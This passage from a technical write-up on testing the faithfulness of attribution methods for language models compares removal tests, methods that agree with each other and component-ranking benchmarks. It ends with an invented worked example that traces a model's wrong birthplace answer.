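A model might also use evidence that the researcher didn't expect. In the example sentence, "love" is also plural, so the model could choose "smile" partly because of "love". A method that credited "love" would then be faithful but score lower. Planting an artificial word reduces this uncertainty, but one decisive word is probably easier to find than evidence spread over a paragraph. None of these tests shows whether a method can find a fact stored in the weights.

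### Comparison with random tokens

Removing any tokens can damage a text and change the output, so a change after removing the highest-scoring tokens doesn't by itself show that the scores were right. Tan and colleagues' masking test on Qwen3 failures didn't mask random tokens for comparison, so it couldn't separate the effect of accurate scores from that of general damage to the text.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, added this comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains:

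$$R = \frac{s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{full}}$ is the prediction score for the whole text, $s_{\text{kept}}$ the score for the kept tokens, and $s_{\text{empty}}$ the score for an empty text. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore preserve $0.22/0.28 = 79\%$ of the prediction.

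They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the chosen words beat 46 of these sets and the other four do as well or better, the win rate is 92%, but the p-value (the chance of doing at least this well if the ranking were no better than random) is $(1 + 4)/(50 + 1) \approx 0.10$. With 50 sets, the p-value can't go below about 0.02, so the test is more useful for averages than for a single output.

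Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the win rate was below 50% when they deleted the other tokens. Fourteen of these used gradient scores, which often favoured function words at the start of a sentence. However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is close to chance.

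The result also depended on how the other tokens were removed. One method, "infill", replaces them with tokens from other examples, so the text keeps its length.

| Model and task | Scores from | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
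| Qwen 2.5 7B, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, the same scores look very good with deletion and worse than random with infill. Replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words caused an even larger change in a small trial on GPT-2, where the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. Across the 28 combinations that used attention, switching from deletion to infill moved five (18%) across a win rate of 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence. They recommend using at least two ways of removing tokens and treating disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

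When a void has flat scores, they hardly rank the tokens, so we would expect a win rate near 50%. We can still compare the random sets with each other. If most preserve about 10% of the prediction but a few preserve 80%, those few probably share a token or combination that matters and that the flat scores missed. If all the sets preserve similar amounts, the even spread of credit may be accurate.

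### When two methods agree

Another common check is to run a second attribution method. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures the change in the output.

AttnLRP can give different scores to two models that compute the same function. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. AttnLRP splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors. If the model computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

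| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computing $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives each input 24 because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients gives each one 8. Neither result depends on the order of multiplication. You et al. found the same problem in a small softmax-free attention model trained on handwritten digits. When they changed only the order of the matrix products, the correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP scores was 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

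They then tested the methods on BERT with short film reviews. They measured the correlation with leave-one-out and also removed tokens in order of score, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two curves.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between removal curves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
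| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |

Holding the attention weights fixed brought LRP much closer to leave-one-out, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that passing credit back through the softmax is a major source of error. But AttnLRP had the largest gap between removal curves, larger even than leave-one-out's. On longer reviews, its gap was 6.36, against 3.14 for leave-one-out.

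Redundancy may explain this, because leave-one-out misses words that can stand in for each other, while the curves come from removing more and more tokens together. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that the other method is wrong.

Agreement can be misleading for the same reason. For $\min(1, a + b)$ with both inputs at 1, the gradient and leave-one-out both wrongly assign zero importance to each input. Some methods also agree because they compute nearly the same thing. Arora and colleagues point out that attribution patching is gradient times input under another name, and that both are equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. Agreement among these methods only repeats the same measurement. Agreement between a gradient method and a test that removes several sources together is better evidence, because they tend to fail for different reasons.

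### Ranking components inside the model

For heads, neurons and other internal sources, researchers can compare methods on the benchmark that Edin and colleagues used for GIM. It overwrites all but the highest-ranked parts of the model with values from a paired prompt that has a different answer. Write $\Delta(k)$ for the right answer's lead over the other answer, in logits, when $k$ parts keep their own values. The share of the model's preference that these parts recover is

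$$F(k) = \frac{\Delta(k) - \Delta(0)}{\Delta(\text{all}) - \Delta(0)}$$

Suppose the right answer leads the other answer by 4 in the full model and trails it by 4 when everything is overwritten. If the chosen parts give the right answer a lead of 2, they recover $(2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$ of the difference. The benchmark calculates $F$ for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the parts to all of them, and takes the area under the curve. A useless ranking scores about 0.25, because $F$ stays near 0 until half of the parts are included, then rises to 1 when all of them are.

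Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking by training. Every part has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number $k$ and gives every part a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. A part with a weight near 1 keeps its own value, and one with a weight near 0 takes its value from the paired prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer's lead. Because $k$ varies, a single ranking has to work for both small and large selections.

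On addition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the methods differed sharply. The last column shows a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the chosen neurons still favor the right answer and gives much more weight to small selections.

| Method | Whole heads and MLPs | Single MLP neurons | Compactness, single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
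| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| AttnLRP | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.89 | 5.52 | 0.46 |

Gradient times input did slightly worse than random on whole heads and MLPs, so a low score for an MLP on an addition problem wouldn't show that the MLP was unimportant. Across the benchmark, the weaker gradient methods' scores differed from those of Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLPs and much less on attention heads.

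For single neurons, gradient times input matched integrated gradients on the main score but did much worse on compactness. It found enough useful neurons for large selections, but often did not rank the most important ones first.

The number of steps also matters. On a similar addition task, integrated gradients scored 0.48 with 5 steps, 1.22 with 10 and 1.21 with 30. A void that appears with 5 steps could therefore disappear with 10, but using more than 10 would probably change little on this task.

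The score of 5.52 needs some caution because, like GIM's scores above 1, it comes from leaving out parts that oppose the right answer. The remaining parts produce that answer well but don't reproduce the model's normal behaviour. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness partly for this reason, and on that measure integrated gradients did slightly better than their own method.

Matryoshka attribution also trains on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The test prompts are new, and some rankings transferred between related tasks, such as from subtraction to addition, so its results aren't just memorisation. But another method could do better on a different kind of test. Because Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole set of paired prompts, it can't directly explain a void in a single answer.

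### The problem with removal

Most of these tests remove something and observe the output. As with baselines, Madsen and colleagues require that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Ordinary language models rarely meet this condition. For example, a review cut to a fifth of its words is unlike most text they have seen.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also objects that a language model may ignore the prompt and answer from its weights. Masking a word then doesn't change the output, whatever score the word received. That result counts against a method that gave the word a high score and supports one that gave it a low score. The removal test and the void would then both indicate that the prompt wasn't needed, but the source could still be in the weights.

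The design of a removal test can also favour certain methods. Some recent tests avoid a sharp cutoff by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this sampling favours methods with higher average scores when the test measures how well the kept text preserves the prediction.

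Suppose method A gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and method B gives them 0.81 and 0.25. Both rank the words the same way, but A keeps 1.4 words on average and B keeps 1.06. A will usually preserve more of the prediction because it keeps more text. A void with all scores near zero would keep almost nothing and do badly, even if its ranking were correct.

Their remedy is to raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

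$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If $\pi$ is 0.53, squaring A's scores gives 0.81 and 0.25, the same as B's, and the advantage disappears. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the model still receives unusual inputs.

Tests based on removal also tend to favour methods based on removal. HETA includes a masking term in its scores, and Matryoshka attribution trains by overwriting parts of the model, so each method already uses an operation similar to the one in its test. The advantage depends on how similar the two kinds of removal are. Leave-one-out removes tokens one at a time, but it did worse than AttnLRP when the test removed many at once. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on the assumption that removing high-scoring text should lower the probability of the original answer. Known-evidence tests don't depend on this assumption, so using both kinds of test is worthwhile.

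### A wrong birthplace, step by step

An invented example shows how to combine the checks. Suppose a painter called Elsa Holm was born in Bergen, but an OLMo model (one of a family of language models with public training data) completes "Elsa Holm was born in the city of" with "Oslo". Integrated gradients, with a zero baseline and 20 steps, gives all eight words of the prompt similar, low scores.

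The researcher should first choose the right output to explain. The logit of "Oslo" is a poor choice because "born in the city of" raises the logits of many cities. The difference between the logits of "Oslo" and "Bergen" is closer to what we want to explain. Suppose this difference is 1.0 at the baseline and 3.0 on the actual prompt, so the attribution scores should sum to 2.0. If one word now stands out, the void was an artefact of choosing the wrong output. In our example, no word stands out, and the scores sum to only 0.8.

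The missing 1.2 is a reason to use more steps. Suppose that with 200 steps the scores sum to 1.9 but remain flat. Then the residual was mostly numerical error, and the flatness has some other cause. If a clear source had appeared instead, the original void would have been an artefact of using too few steps. If the residual had stayed large, the researcher could look for a sudden switch between experts, or run the code on a linear model to check for mistakes.

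The researcher next checks the baseline, because a zero baseline compares the prompt with no text at all and doesn't isolate what this particular name contributed. When the researcher replaces "Elsa Holm" with ten invented Norwegian names, Oslo's average lead is still 2.8, so her own name adds only about 0.2. The model would apparently answer "Oslo" for almost any Norwegian. If the lead had fallen to zero with the other names, the model would probably have linked Oslo to her in particular, and that link would not have shown up in the flat scores.

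This raises the possibility that the model is responding to a name that sounds Norwegian. To test it, the researcher replaces the first name and surname with English ones, separately and then together:

| Name in the prompt | Oslo's lead over Bergen |
|---|---|
| Elsa Holm | 3.0 |
| Emily Holm | 2.7 |
| Elsa Carter | 2.7 |
| Emily Carter | 0.4 |

Replacing either name lowers the lead by 0.3, but replacing both lowers it by 2.6. Each name alone is enough to suggest Norway, so a test of one word at a time would miss most of their effect. The eight words form only 28 pairs, so the researcher can also replace each of the other 27 pairs and check that a drop this large is unusual. Using ordinary words and names as replacements keeps the text closer to what the model saw in training. If no group of words had mattered, the preference for Oslo would more likely be a default stored in the weights.

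The prompt tests explain why the model answered Oslo, but they don't show whether it has stored Bergen as the birthplace. To find out, the researcher can ask the question several more times in different words and check the model's internal states, for example with the features for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found. If "Bergen" keeps appearing in the other answers, the model has probably stored the birthplace but didn't use it in the original answer. If "Bergen" never appears and the unfamiliar-name features are active, the model more likely lacks the fact, although these features are too unreliable to settle a single case.

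The last check is the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in OLMo's training data that match the model's output word for word. The single word "Oslo" would match far too many documents, so the researcher should look for passages that contain her name and a city. There are three main possibilities:

- A passage says that she was born in Oslo. The model may have learned the mistake from it.
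- A passage says Bergen. The correct fact was in the data, but the model either didn't store it or didn't retrieve it.
- No passage mentions her birthplace. A guess becomes more likely, but an exact search can miss a translation, a paraphrase or a different spelling of her name.

A matching passage in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it. Retraining the model without the passage could test this, but that is usually too expensive for a large model. When a developer keeps the training data secret, researchers can use controlled fine-tuning to add facts themselves and see how an attribution method behaves on them, but this can't show where the answer being traced came from.
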